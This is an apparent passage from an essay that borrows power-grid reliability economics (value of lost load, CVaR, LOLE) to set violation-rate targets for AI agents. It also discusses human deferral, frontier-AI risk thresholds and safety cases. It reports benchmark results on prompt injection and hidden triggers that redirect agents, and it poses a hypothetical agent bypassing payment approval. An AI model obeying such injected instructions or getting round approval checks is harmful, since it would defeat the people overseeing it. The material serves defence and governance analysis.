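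The small-business figure looks absurdly high because it divides a moderate loss by a tiny amount of electricity. A shop that loses $1,000 of trade in an hour, and would have used 1.5 kilowatt-hours, has a VOLL of about $667,000 per megawatt-hour. Brattle gives the same explanation and notes that the figure is at the high end of other studies.

Small businesses also strongly influence the average. The four one-hour figures are consistent only if small businesses use between 2% and 5% of the electricity, however the other classes divide the rest. Yet small businesses contribute more than a third of the $35,685. An error in the figure for this class, the least typical one, would therefore substantially affect the statewide number.

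The average also depends on which customers the operator would cut off. Factories connected directly to the high-voltage network usually keep their power in a shortage. Leaving them out raises the one-hour figure to $61,394, which Brattle suggests may be more relevant to decisions about new plants. ERCOT recommended the lower figure, which includes these factories, because it knew of no other region that left them out.

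The hourly cost of an outage also depends on how long it lasts. Cutting off one megawatt of demand for four hours costs about $53,000, whereas four separate one-hour cuts cost about $143,000. Under the CONE / VOLL rule, both count as four hours of shortage.

A newer British survey, NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain*, arrived at £23,271 per megawatt-hour, almost the same as London Economics' earlier figure of £23,575 in 2025 prices. The figures are close even though people asked for less compensation for a short outage than before, because they also used less electricity. NERA also found that customers care more about losing power in winter, although the winter figure per megawatt-hour is lower because they use more electricity then. NERA asks whether the industry should stop quoting VoLL per megawatt-hour at all.

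### The same rule for an agent

A company can balance the same two costs for an agent. If the agent takes N consequential actions a year, with a violation rate of p per action and an average loss of L per violation, the expected yearly loss is N × L × p.

The company also needs to know what safeguards cost. A convenient assumption is that lowering the rate from p₀, its level without extra safeguards, to p costs

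a × ln(p₀/p)

a year, where ln is the natural logarithm. The constant a is the yearly price of a proportional improvement. Each halving of the violation rate costs 0.69a, whether it takes the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 or from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. A tenfold reduction costs 2.3a.

This cost curve is an assumption that nobody has established for agents. It has a precedent in the grid, where each extra megawatt costs about the same and the remaining risk falls roughly exponentially as capacity grows. Together, these produce a logarithmic cost curve.

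The company wants the lowest total of N × L × p + a × ln(p₀/p). A small reduction in p saves N × L per unit and costs a/p per unit. The two are equal when

p* = a / (N × L)

where p* is the cheapest rate. At that rate the expected yearly loss, N × L × p*, is exactly a. If a company expects to lose more than a each year, it should spend more on safeguards, and if it expects to lose less, it has already spent too much. The starting rate p₀ affects the bill but not the best rate, as long as p₀ is higher than p*.

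Suppose the account agent takes 1,000,000 consequential actions a year, a violation costs $20,000 on average, and *a* is $200,000. Then *p\** is 200,000 / (1,000,000 × 20,000), or 1 in 100,000, and the company should expect ten violations a year. The next table uses a starting rate of 1 in 1,000, at which violations would cost $20 million a year.

| Violation rate per action | Expected loss | Safeguard cost | Total | Extra cost over the cheapest |
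|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $2,000,000 | $461,000 | $2,461,000 | $1,339,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | $400,000 | $782,000 | $1,182,000 | $61,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $200,000 | $921,000 | $1,121,000 | none |
| 1 in 200,000 | $100,000 | $1,060,000 | $1,160,000 | $39,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $20,000 | $1,382,000 | $1,402,000 | $281,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | $2,000 | $1,842,000 | $1,844,000 | $723,000 |

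On these figures, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000,000, the agent's equivalent of one failure in ten years, would cost $723,000 a year more than the cheapest choice. The extra cost could be justified only if a violation did far more than $20,000 of harm.

The formula also helps in choosing between a per-action target and an annual one. A company pays for building an automatic check once, so a stays the same when the agent's workload doubles. The cheapest rate then halves and violations stay at ten a year, which suits an annual target. Human review has to be paid for on every action, so a grows in proportion to N. When the workload doubles, the cheapest rate therefore stays at 1 in 100,000 and violations double, which suits a per-action target.

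It also determines how to divide a failure budget between kinds of action. Suppose wrongful deletions and wrongful updates each cost $20,000, but a is $180,000 for deletions and $20,000 for updates. Each type's expected loss should equal its a, so the cheapest plan allows nine wrongful deletions and one wrongful update a year. Wrongful deletions get most of the budget because they are nine times as expensive to prevent. The split doesn't depend on how many deletions and updates the agent carries out.

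A company can put the result into practice either by capping the number of violations or by charging each team L per violation and letting it choose its own safeguards. *Capacity Expansion Planning under Uncertainty subject to Expected Energy Not Served Constraints* (Zampara, Ávila and Papavasiliou, 2025) explains that the two are equivalent in theory for a grid, because for any cap on unserved energy there is a price that leads planners to build the same plants. On a model of the European grid, a set of explicit caps was 1.6% cheaper than charging VOLL, barely more than the solution method's 1.3% margin of error. The equivalence depends on setting the right price, and a company unsure of L may find a cap easier to explain and check.

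### Which way to err

No company will know a and L exactly, so the cost of missing the best rate matters. If the actual rate is k times p*, the extra cost is

a × (k − 1 − ln k)

A rate twice as high as p* adds 0.31a to the total cost, and a rate half as high adds 0.19a. In the example, these come to $61,000 and $39,000, or about 5% and 3% of the total. The gap grows with the size of the error. If a company's estimate of L is wrong by a factor of five, as European estimates of VOLL can be, a rate that is too loose adds 2.39a and one that is too strict adds 0.81a.

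In Ontario Hydro's cost study, total cost was nearly flat around its minimum, so the planners had to use judgement, and they chose a point on the more reliable side. When two options cost almost the same, it makes sense to choose the one with fewer failures.

But the case for erring on the strict side depends on how fast the cost of safeguards rises as the violation rate falls. If that cost doubled each time the rate halved, setting the rate at half the best value would add as much to the total cost as setting it at twice the best value. If the cost of safeguards rose faster than that, being too strict by a given factor would be more expensive than being too lenient by the same factor. A company that can improve its agent only by withdrawing it from useful work may be in that position.

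### What deferring to a person costs

The best measurements of a safeguard's cost come from systems that either act or pass a case to a person. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, tested one such system on multiple-choice questions. Three language models answered each question and discussed it for up to four rounds. None of the three was among the most capable models now available.

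After each round, the system looked up the most similar moments in past discussions and counted how often the leading answer had been right. It then subtracted one allowance for chance and another for imperfect similarity. The system gave the answer if this cautious estimate reached a threshold, and passed the question to a person if no round reached it.

The user sets the allowed risk, the probability that the system answers and is wrong. The method reserves five percentage points of this for its own possible errors, so at an allowed risk of 15%, the system answers only when the cautious estimate is at least 90%. The table covers MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and ARC (school science).

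| Allowed risk | MMLU-Pro: answered | MMLU-Pro: answered wrongly | BIG-Bench Hard: answered | ARC: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 29.8% | 0.6% | 74.9% | 0% |
| 20% | 48.8% | 1.5% | 80.3% | 74.4% |
| 25% | 57.0% | 2.2% | 82.6% | 92.5% |
| 30% | 64.1% | 3.1% | 84.0% | 97.3% |

*All percentages are shares of all questions in the test*

The effect of lowering the allowed risk from 30% to 15% varied widely between tasks. The system sent 9 more questions in every hundred to a person on BIG-Bench Hard and 34 more on MMLU-Pro, while on ARC it sent all of them. On a fourth test, MuSR, which had few past examples and a high error rate, it sent every question to a person at every risk level in the table.

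These results allow a rough check of the logarithmic cost curve, which assumes that each halving of the failure rate costs the same amount. On MMLU-Pro, the assumption roughly holds: each halving of the share answered wrongly, from 3.1% down to 0.6%, meant deferring another 14 or 15 questions in every hundred. If a person charged $1 to check a question, each halving would cost about $145,000 on a million questions, close to the $139,000 in the account agent example. The curve fits ARC much less well, because the number of extra deferrals per halving rose from about 17 in every hundred questions to about 38 as the limit tightened.

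Even on MMLU-Pro, giving people more of the questions can lower the error rate only so far. At an error rate of 0.6%, people handle 70 of every hundred questions. Halving the rate twice more, to about 0.15%, would leave them handling nearly all of the questions, and the rate would still be 150 times 1 in 100,000. If each wrong answer cost $20,000, expected losses at a 0.15% error rate would be $30 million a year, while having people check everything would cost $1 million, assuming they made no mistakes. For a task like this, the system can't reach the violation rate that the formula gives as cheapest, and the cheapest choice is not to let it act alone.

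In these experiments, the system leaves some questions unanswered because it uses too little evidence to prove that the risk is within the limit. At an allowed risk of 10%, its cautious estimate must reach 95%, but it consults at most 512 past cases, and the allowance for chance with that many is almost eight percentage points. Even if all 512 had been right, the estimate would be only about 92%, so the system could never answer. More data lets the system answer more questions under the same guarantee. When Wang and colleagues cut the number of past cases on MMLU-Pro from 5,319 to 1,329, the share answered at an allowed risk of 15% fell from 26.8% to 0.1%.

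A simpler method, which tunes a single confidence threshold, answered 97.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions under the same 15% limit and got 14.5% of all questions wrong. The other method also complied, but its error rate was only a twenty-fifth of the limit. A company that estimates a from its own safeguards therefore needs to measure the violation rate those safeguards achieve as well as the rate they guarantee.

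### The loss per violation

The remaining input is L, which should include losses to third parties as well as to the company. No survey like the one in Texas exists for agents, so a company would probably begin with its own records of past violations, which can be badly misleading.

Suppose that 99 violations in 100 cost $2,000 each to fix and the other costs $1.8 million. The average is about $20,000, as in the example. At ten violations a year, the company would see an expensive one about once a decade. In roughly nine years out of ten, that year's records would contain only cheap ones, and the company would conclude that L was $2,000.

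The formula would then give a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. The company would save about $461,000 a year on safeguards, but its expected losses would rise by $1.8 million a year, even though most of its violations would still cost only $2,000 each.

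## Setting separate limits for rare, severe failures

Two agents could each lose an average of $200,000 a year in very different ways. A steady agent might commit ten violations a year at $20,000 each. A volatile agent might usually commit none, but have a 1% chance each year of a violation that costs $20 million. The two are equally bad if only expected losses are compared. But a company can budget for the steady agent's losses, while a single failure by the volatile agent could bankrupt the company.

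### The worst 1% of years

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. To find it for the worst 1% of years, imagine 10,000 possible years for one agent, rank them by loss and average the worst 100. If the steady agent's violations are independent, it commits about 19 of them in each of those years, so its CVaR is about $0.4 million. The volatile agent loses $20 million in all 100, so its CVaR is $20 million. In symbols,

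CVaR = (1/s) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − s to 1

where s is the share of worst cases and q(u) is the loss that a fraction u of years do not exceed.

CVaR depends on the share of worst years it averages. Over the worst 5% of years, the volatile agent's CVaR falls to $4 million, because the agent loses $20 million in a fifth of those years and nothing in the rest. A company that sets a CVaR limit therefore has to choose both a share of years and a dollar limit.

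Costs alone can justify separate limits, even for a company with no special aversion to disasters. In the earlier example, 99 of every 100 violations cost $2,000 each and the other costs $1.8 million. The cheapest single rate allowed ten violations a year, including a severe one about once a decade. Suppose the company can guard against minor and severe violations separately, with a equal to $100,000 for each type. The cheapest plan then allows 50 minor violations a year and one severe violation every 18 years. Expected losses stay at $200,000 a year, but safeguards cost about $103,000 less because the company no longer tries as hard to prevent a $2,000 mistake as a $1.8 million one.

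Whether a disaster deserves more weight than its expected cost depends partly on how well the agent's owner can spread the risk. A company with 1,000 volatile agents expects about ten $20 million losses a year, or $200 million in total. If the agents fail independently, the worst 1% of years cost on average a little under twice that, so the expected cost describes the risk fairly well. If they all fail together, as copies of one model might, the expected cost is the same, but the worst 1% of years cost $20 billion each.

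### Rates tied to severity

Aviation regulators limit each catastrophic failure condition to one occurrence per billion flight hours. Such a condition is a type of failure that could prevent an aeroplane from flying on and landing safely. *AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance on aircraft systems, explains the reasoning. Failures of the aeroplane's systems caused about 10% of serious accidents, and it seemed reasonable to require new designs to do no worse, which led to a limit of one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours.

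Engineers could check that limit only by analysing all the systems together. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily", that an aeroplane has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions. As the training firm Sassofia (2024) explains, they divided the limit equally among the conditions, which gives one in a billion for each. This is the union bound with equal shares, so the limit for the whole aeroplane is a hundred times the famous one-in-a-billion figure.

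The accident record supports the limit of one in ten million, but no comparable evidence supports the figure of 100 dangerous failure conditions. A design with 1,000 of them, each exactly at its limit, would have ten times the intended total rate. Regulators have since carried the one-in-a-billion limit for each condition over to new kinds of aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, Europe's regulator plans to apply it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, though these aircraft may have a very different number of dangerous failure conditions.

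Regulators allow less severe failures to happen more often. A hazardous condition, which could kill or seriously injure a few people, may occur about once in ten million flight hours. A major one, which cuts safety margins or adds heavily to the crew's workload, may occur about once in 100,000 hours. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration rule, standardised the criteria for assessing different systems on large aeroplanes, including flight controls and engines.

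IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets limits on how often a safety system may fail according to how much protection the hazard requires. It defines four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, level 1 permits between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 permits between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

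Suppose a tank would overflow dangerously once in ten years without a shutdown system, and its owner will tolerate one overflow in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which falls in level 3. The levels are powers of ten, chosen for convenience, and the standard lets its users decide what risk is tolerable.

A company could treat an approval check on an agent in the same way. If the account agent would attempt a ruinous transfer once a year, and the company will tolerate one going through every 1,000 years, the check may miss at most 1 such attempt in 1,000. That rate is far easier to test than one in a billion actions, although the company also has to know how often the agent attempts such a transfer.

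### What one grid average leaves out

Grid planners have begun to use other measures alongside LOLE. ESIG (2024), an association of energy specialists, argues that longer and larger shortages do disproportionate damage, while LOLE counts all shortages equally. *Beyond expected values* adds that because LOLE is an average over many simulated years, it gives no information about the extreme ones.

The cost evidence is less clear than ESIG suggests. In the Texas survey, a single four-hour outage cost customers much less than four separate one-hour outages. ESIG's point is more convincing for outages that last for days or affect a whole region, as in Texas during Winter Storm Uri in 2021.

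Looney, Singh and Xie (2026), in *A New Analytical Method and Interpretation of Loss-of-Load Counts*, tested how much the pattern of shortages can change while LOLE stays the same. They used a standard test grid with 32 generating units and a peak demand of 2,850 megawatts. In one version they halved how often the units broke down and doubled the repair time, and in another they did the reverse, so each unit was out of service for the same share of the time in every version.

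| Breakdown and repair speed | Shortages a year | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Half the normal rate | 1.85 | 5.1 hours |
| Normal | 2.02 | 4.7 hours |
| Twice the normal rate | 2.37 | 4.0 hours |

In all three versions, the loss-of-load expectation (LOLE), calculated from daily peaks, was 1.37 days a year and the total time in shortage was 9.4 hours. But the number of separate shortages rose by 28% from the slowest version to the fastest. Simulating a million years for each version gave frequencies that matched these results.

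The experiment concerns the frequency and length of shortfalls, not their size. Expected unserved energy is also the same in all three versions, because the chance of having any given amount of capacity available in an hour does not change, so adding that measure to LOLE would not reveal the difference. For an agent, the equivalent change would be from a few long episodes of misbehaviour to many short ones, which could matter if a company needs several hours to notice and stop an episode.

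The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids, now uses more than LOLE. In *Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, Moura and Hegerle (2026) describe risk ratings that combine the target of one day in ten years with load-loss criteria from a workshop NERC held with the National Academy of Engineering. In *Evolving Planning Criteria for a Sustainable Power Grid*, Lauby, Singh and colleagues (2026) call the one-day-in-ten-years target insufficient by itself and give NERC's recommended thresholds for two further measures.

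| Risk | Expected shortage hours a year | Expected unserved energy, share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 0.1 | Zero or nearly zero |
| Medium | 0.1 to 2.4 | Up to 0.002% |
| High | Above 2.4 | Above 0.002% |

The boundaries for high risk are 2.4 hours a year, which is the common misreading of one day in ten years, and 0.002%, which is Australia's reliability standard. Both new measures are also averages. They give more information about length and size, but they can still be the same for a small shortage every year and a huge one every century, just as expected loss can be the same for the steady agent and the volatile one.

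Some electricity reliability standards directly limit shortages in bad years. According to DESNZ's *Exploring Reliability Standard Metrics in a Net Zero Transition* (2023), a study for the British energy department, Belgium allows three hours of shortage in an average year and 20 hours at the 95th percentile, the level that only one year in 20 should exceed. Brazil, which depends on hydropower, adopted several limits on bad cases in 2019, after a drought. One caps unserved energy in the worst 1% of cases at 5% of the year's demand. Texas now has three limits because a single limit may understate what extreme events require, according to ERCOT's *Trending Topic Reliability Standard* (2024).

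A percentile is a weaker limit than CVaR because it ignores how bad outcomes get beyond the chosen point. A grid with 75 hours of shortage in 4% of years and none in the others averages three hours a year. Its 95th percentile is zero, so it passes both Belgian tests. The severe years would show up in its CVaR, because the worst 5% of years average 60 hours of shortage. The volatile agent would also pass a 95th-percentile test, because its loss at that percentile is zero.

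### The price of a second limit in Britain

The British study examined whether a limit of three hours of LOLE would still be adequate as wind and solar power replace plants that can run on demand. Breakdowns at separate power stations are mostly independent, but a calm, dark week in winter reduces wind and solar output across the country and its neighbours. Such weeks could leave most years with no shortage and a few with long ones, without changing the average hours of shortage per year.

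The consultants kept LOLE at three hours and simulated each year from 2025 to 2034 more than a thousand times under two scenarios. In the government's scenario, the average shortage stayed at about three hours. In the grid operator's scenario, which had flatter daily demand, it rose from about three hours to more than five. Most other measures changed little, and the consultants found limited evidence for abandoning LOLE.

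They then added a second limit to the grid operator's scenario, an average of three hours per shortage. Meeting it took 13% more capacity, an extra 7 gigawatts by 2034, and cost £343 million in that year, not counting any effect on the cost of running the system. Shortages became less frequent as well as shorter, so LOLE fell below three hours a year.

That is about £49 a year for each extra kilowatt, close to the CONE used to set Britain's three-hour standard. Under the CONE / VOLL rule, adding capacity to a system already at three hours brings little net benefit. The second limit is therefore worth its price only if long shortages do more harm per hour than the standard VOLL implies, or if the extra plants bring other savings.

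The study found no established method for setting several targets together, and could not determine from public documents how Belgium had chosen its two. The study's own limit of three hours per shortage was meant to correct a conventional standard, but it was also set largely by convention, because the study used the modelled level for 2025 and assumed that current performance is acceptable.

### Whether risk aversion justifies more protection

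Australia's reliability standard caps expected unserved energy at 0.002% of demand. The grid operator has argued that this standard wrongly treats consumers as indifferent to risk, and the country's energy rule-maker asked the Brattle Group to examine the argument. In *High-Impact, Low-Probability Events and the Framework for Reliability*, Brown, Lessem and colleagues (2019) distinguish two reasons why people pay to avoid risk. The first is that an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, so losing most of one's wealth hurts disproportionately. The second is loss aversion, which means that people dislike small losses more than they like equal gains. This helps explain why they buy warranties on washing machines.

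They concluded that the wealth argument does not apply to ordinary supply shortages. The operator rotates the cuts, so even a severe shortage should cause each household only a small loss. Loss aversion might still justify more protection, but they knew of no survey asking whether customers would pay for it. They also found no clear case of policymakers choosing an option explicitly because of risk aversion.

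The conclusion depends on the rotation, and agents have nothing like it. A disastrous violation may fall entirely on one company or one customer. Suppose a company's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its wealth, a common textbook assumption. If it has $25 million, a 1% chance of losing $20 million is as bad for it as a certain loss of about $400,000, twice the expected loss of $200,000. For a company with $1 billion, the equivalent certain loss is about $202,000, so the expected loss is a nearly exact measure of the harm. The case for a separate limit therefore depends on how large the loss is relative to the resources of whoever would bear it.

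Brown and colleagues also found that grid operators buy more protection than their standards require. PJM's arrangements for buying capacity were consistent with about 0.01 shortages a year, a tenth of its target. The operators might know that their models miss some disasters, or might want spare plants to deal with network faults as well. Another possible explanation is that the operators would be blamed for a shortage, while their customers pay for the reserves. Managers who approve safeguards for an agent could have the same incentive to buy extra protection if the money doesn't come from their own budgets.

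### A tail budget inside one task

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* is a working system that sets a separate limit for an agent by comparing each step's estimated tail risk with a remaining budget. It gives every tool call a score. Rules first classify the call as low, medium, high or critical risk based on the tool's name, any personal data or passwords in the request, and whether the request goes outside the company. These classes have base scores of 0.5, 2, 6 and 12. The system multiplies the base score by 0.8 if the action only reads data and by 2.2 if it cannot be undone. Sending something outside the company multiplies the score by a further 1.8, and personal data can raise it again.

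These rules alone assign about 0.4 to reading an internal file, about 13 to deleting an internal record, and about 48 to deleting a record on an outside system. A language model then assesses the call in context, and the system combines the two assessments.

The agent might carry out a step in different ways, with better or worse results. The system therefore generates 200 possible outputs for the step, scores them and takes a weighted average of the worst 5%. This is a spectral risk measure, which is similar to CVaR but gives the worst outcomes more weight. With the published settings, the worst output gets only about 5% more weight than the mildest of those averaged, so the result is almost the same as CVaR.

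All the steps in a task share a budget of 20, and each completed step uses some of it. If the next step is estimated to use exactly what remains, the agent takes the step and then stops. If the estimate is higher, the agent gets three chances to find an acceptable alternative. If all three fail, the system gives a safe standard reply and ends the task. An agent that has already used 13 to delete one internal record would probably not have enough left to delete another.

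The researchers tested the system with four main language models on Agent Security Bench, a set of tasks in which attackers try to make an agent misuse its tools. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | No defence | Best competing defence | Tail-risk budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Malicious instructions in material the agent reads | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
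| A hidden trigger that changes the agent's plan | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

Without an attack, defended agents performed about as well as undefended ones, at 63.6% compared with 61.8%. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, the system cut successful attacks on GPT-5.2 from 6.8% to 1.4%, again with almost no loss of useful work. These are success rates under deliberate attack, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would break its rules in ordinary use.

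The researchers also replaced the tail measure with a plain average. Attacks through the user's request then succeeded 78.9% of the time, slightly more than with no defence. That result supports using a tail measure, but the average of all outcomes is never higher than the average of the worst ones, so the same budget of 20 is a looser limit for the plain average. A fairer comparison would have adjusted the budget for each measure. Removing the extra weight on the worst outcomes raised the attack success rate to 62.5%. Such a large effect is hard to explain when the weights are nearly equal.

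The protected system took 2.34 times as much computation to run as an undefended agent. In a test with GPT-4o, it flagged 37% of harmless cases as risky and missed 4% of the risky ones. Most competing defences raised more false alarms.

The researchers chose the budget of 20 after trying values from 5 to 10,000, because it gave a good balance between safety and useful work on their tests. The budget is measured in the system's own risk scores, which do not convert into dollars or a yearly probability. Each task starts with a fresh budget, so an agent that handles 100,000 tasks a year has no limit on its total risk for the year. A company would still have to decide how many disasters it could accept and find out what budget per task would keep it within that number.

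### Limits that rest on the weakest estimates

Critics can fairly object that a tail limit makes expensive decisions depend on the least reliable part of a model. Brown and colleagues warn that a grid model may leave out some disasters, or understate their likelihood or the damage they do. Even a very large simulation contains few severe shortages. In a study of Victoria, Australia, the grid operator simulated more than 20 million hours, and fewer than 0.03% had shortages. The shortage exceeded one gigawatt in only 5% of those hours, so the evidence on the largest shortages came from roughly 300 simulated hours.

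Sampling has the same weakness for agents. If one possible output in 10,000 would be disastrous, a sample of 200 outputs has only a 2% chance of containing it. If the rate is one in ten million, the chance is 1 in 50,000. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* can therefore catch visibly dangerous steps, but it will almost never detect a very rare failure in advance. Rates this low would also be hard to measure with any realistic amount of testing before deployment.

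The objection that nobody can estimate the tail also applies to averages that depend on it. The volatile agent's expected loss of $200,000 comes entirely from the 1% chance of losing $20 million. If the true chance is 2%, the expected loss is actually $400,000, while the CVaR for the worst 1% of years is still $20 million.

An error in the size of the loss affects both measures equally, and size is often easier to control than probability. Suppose the volatile agent could lose $20 million only by making fraudulent payments, and the bank caps its payments at $100,000 a day. If staff check the account every evening and stop the agent as soon as they find a fraud, one failure costs at most $100,000. The company can rely on that maximum without knowing whether the yearly chance of failure is 1% or 5%, provided the agent cannot change the cap and the staff do not miss the fraud.

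## Governing agents without a binding number

Some people conclude from the weakness of these estimates that no failure probability for AI should be binding. They don't object to estimating risks, only to deciding whether an agent may operate based on an estimate alone. Instead, they would have companies test what a system can do, attach safeguards to particular abilities and justify each release in writing.

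### The case against a binding number

A binding limit is only as good as the estimate a company compares with it. Nuclear engineers can often start from records of how frequently components fail. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), numerical estimates of AI risk usually come from consulting experts instead. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

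AI systems also change too fast to build up a failure record. Suppose the limit for the account agent is one violation in ten years, and the company replaces the underlying model every six months. An agent that exactly met the limit would go through 20 models, on average, for each violation. The company could never learn from experience whether any one model met the limit.

The harms are also open-ended because people can use a general-purpose model in many different ways. Anyone who estimates its risk must first decide which harms count. A regulator might include thefts that criminals commit with an agent's help but leave out the jobs that the agent replaces, which would lower the estimate without making anyone safer.

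A binding number also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Suppose a regulator bans any agent with an estimated violation rate above 1 in 100,000, and defensible estimates for one agent range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 500,000. The developer will defend the lowest estimate, 1 in 500,000. If the regulator accepts it, the approval rests on assumptions that nobody can disprove, and the precise figure makes the decision look more scientific than it is.

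These objections are much weaker for common, minor violations. If the account agent broke a rule once in 10,000 actions, it would do so about 50 times in six months, which is enough to measure the rate. The case against a binding number is strongest for rare, severe failures, which have been the subject of most of the debate, especially attacks people might carry out with an AI model's help.

### Thresholds for abilities

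A capability threshold is an ability that triggers certain safeguards once a model has it. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking applies to a model that can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Some laws also use compute thresholds, which are based on how much computation was used to train a model. These are easy to check but only loosely related to danger, so they are mainly useful for choosing which models to examine.

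The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capability thresholds an effective compromise because they are easier to measure than risk and closer to actual harm than computation is. It acknowledges that they can miss how people will use a system after release. The Forum's members wrote many of the frameworks that use these thresholds, so its support for them is unsurprising.

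Companies usually test first whether a model has an ability that calls for safeguards. If it does, they add the safeguards and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This lets them postpone expensive safeguards until a model needs them.

A company could treat the account agent the same way. It might test whether the agent can bypass a copy of the company's payment approval system. If the agent succeeds, the company would have to move payments to a system the agent cannot reach, then review the evidence before letting the agent continue.

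The second step requires a judgement, which companies increasingly support with a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains one about misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It claims, among other things, that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and that certain catastrophic harms are "likely to be mitigated". Critics can challenge each claim separately, which is much harder when a company publishes only a final probability.

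However, readers need to know what probabilities the company means by these words, because the same words can describe very different risks. Suppose "unlikely" means a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and "likely to be mitigated" means that safeguards would stop the harm 80% of the time. The chance of a catastrophe is then 2%. If the same words mean 1% and 95%, the chance is 0.05%, which is forty times lower.

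Companies can also commit to completing specific tasks. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's reward programme combined. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of success by the January 2027 deadline, and it completed the goal in October 2026. A task like this has a clear end point, but it sets no limit on how often the safeguards may fail.

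When models are judged case by case, the standard can drift. Many companies ask how much risk a model adds to what is already available. If each of 15 successive models raises the total risk by 5%, no single release looks important, but the total risk doubles. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Comparing every model with what was available on a fixed date would avoid it, but could hold back careful companies while their competitors went ahead.

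As of June 2025, OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor had released a similar model without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic and Google had related provisions. Capability thresholds therefore do not necessarily bind a company more firmly than a number would.

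### Using a number as a guide

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for a middle position between a binding number and no number. It considers risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds concern harm itself, while a capability is only a rough sign of harm. A company that measured every danger in the same units, such as expected deaths, could also divide its safety spending more consistently. And if it set the limit before estimating the risk, it could not decide afterwards that whatever risk it had found was acceptable.

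The main drawback of risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

For the account agent, the method might work like this:

1. The company decides to tolerate one ruinous payment in 1,000 years.
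2. It builds a risk model, which traces how such a payment could happen. It estimates that an attacker will trick the agent into attempting one about once a year, and that the bank will miss 1 in 50 of the payments that get past the approval system.
3. It works out how capable the agent can be before the risk is too high. Since 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/1,000, the agent may get past the approval system in at most 1 attempt in 20.
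4. It sets the capability threshold there. If the agent succeeds more often in tests, the company must add a safeguard.

The result depends heavily on the estimates in the second step. If attackers trick the agent ten times a year, the threshold should be 1 in 200. Koessler and colleagues therefore want the number to inform the capability threshold without determining it. A company with good reason to distrust its calculation might keep a threshold that the calculation did not support.

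They take the same view of comparing a risk estimate directly with a limit. Exceeding the limit need not lead to an automatic ban. The company might instead have to run more tests, or tell its board or a regulator, who might have the power to stop the release.

They also suggest ways to reduce the incentive to produce low estimates. A regulator could require outside assessors, or have a different person estimate each stage of an attack so that no single assessor produces the total. These precautions make the estimates harder to manipulate, but they cannot supply missing data.

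### The nuclear and aviation analogy

At the AI Action Summit in 2025, experts discussed whether numerical targets like those used in aviation could be applied to AI. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises the discussion under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that advanced AI systems are new, constantly changing and usable for almost anything, and that there are few past incidents to learn from. They also noted that setting any threshold involves value judgements, which a precise probability can conceal.

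Others at the meeting objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. Grid planners also adopted their "one day in ten years" standard before they had good data on what shortages cost. Lack of experience is therefore not a decisive reason to avoid numbers altogether.

But the nuclear precedent only partly supports a binding limit. Koessler and colleagues explain that American nuclear regulators use their numerical safety goals to help decide what requirements to impose on power plants, and they propose a similar guiding role for such goals in AI.

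British nuclear regulators consider an annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

This arrangement can work with rough estimates. Suppose the best estimate is 1 in 100,000 and could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The true risk would still lie between the two limits, so the operator would know which rule applied. A company with an equally rough estimate of an agent's violation rate could use the same approach, but it would have to choose the two limits.

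### What the experts thought

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts from universities, governments, companies and civil society, out of 379 invited to take part in September and October 2024. The respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some questions. The table gives the average ratings most relevant to binding numbers.

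| Statement, in brief | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a threshold for unacceptable risk | 1.25 |
| A lack of reliable methods for estimating risk is a problem for risk thresholds | 1.23 |
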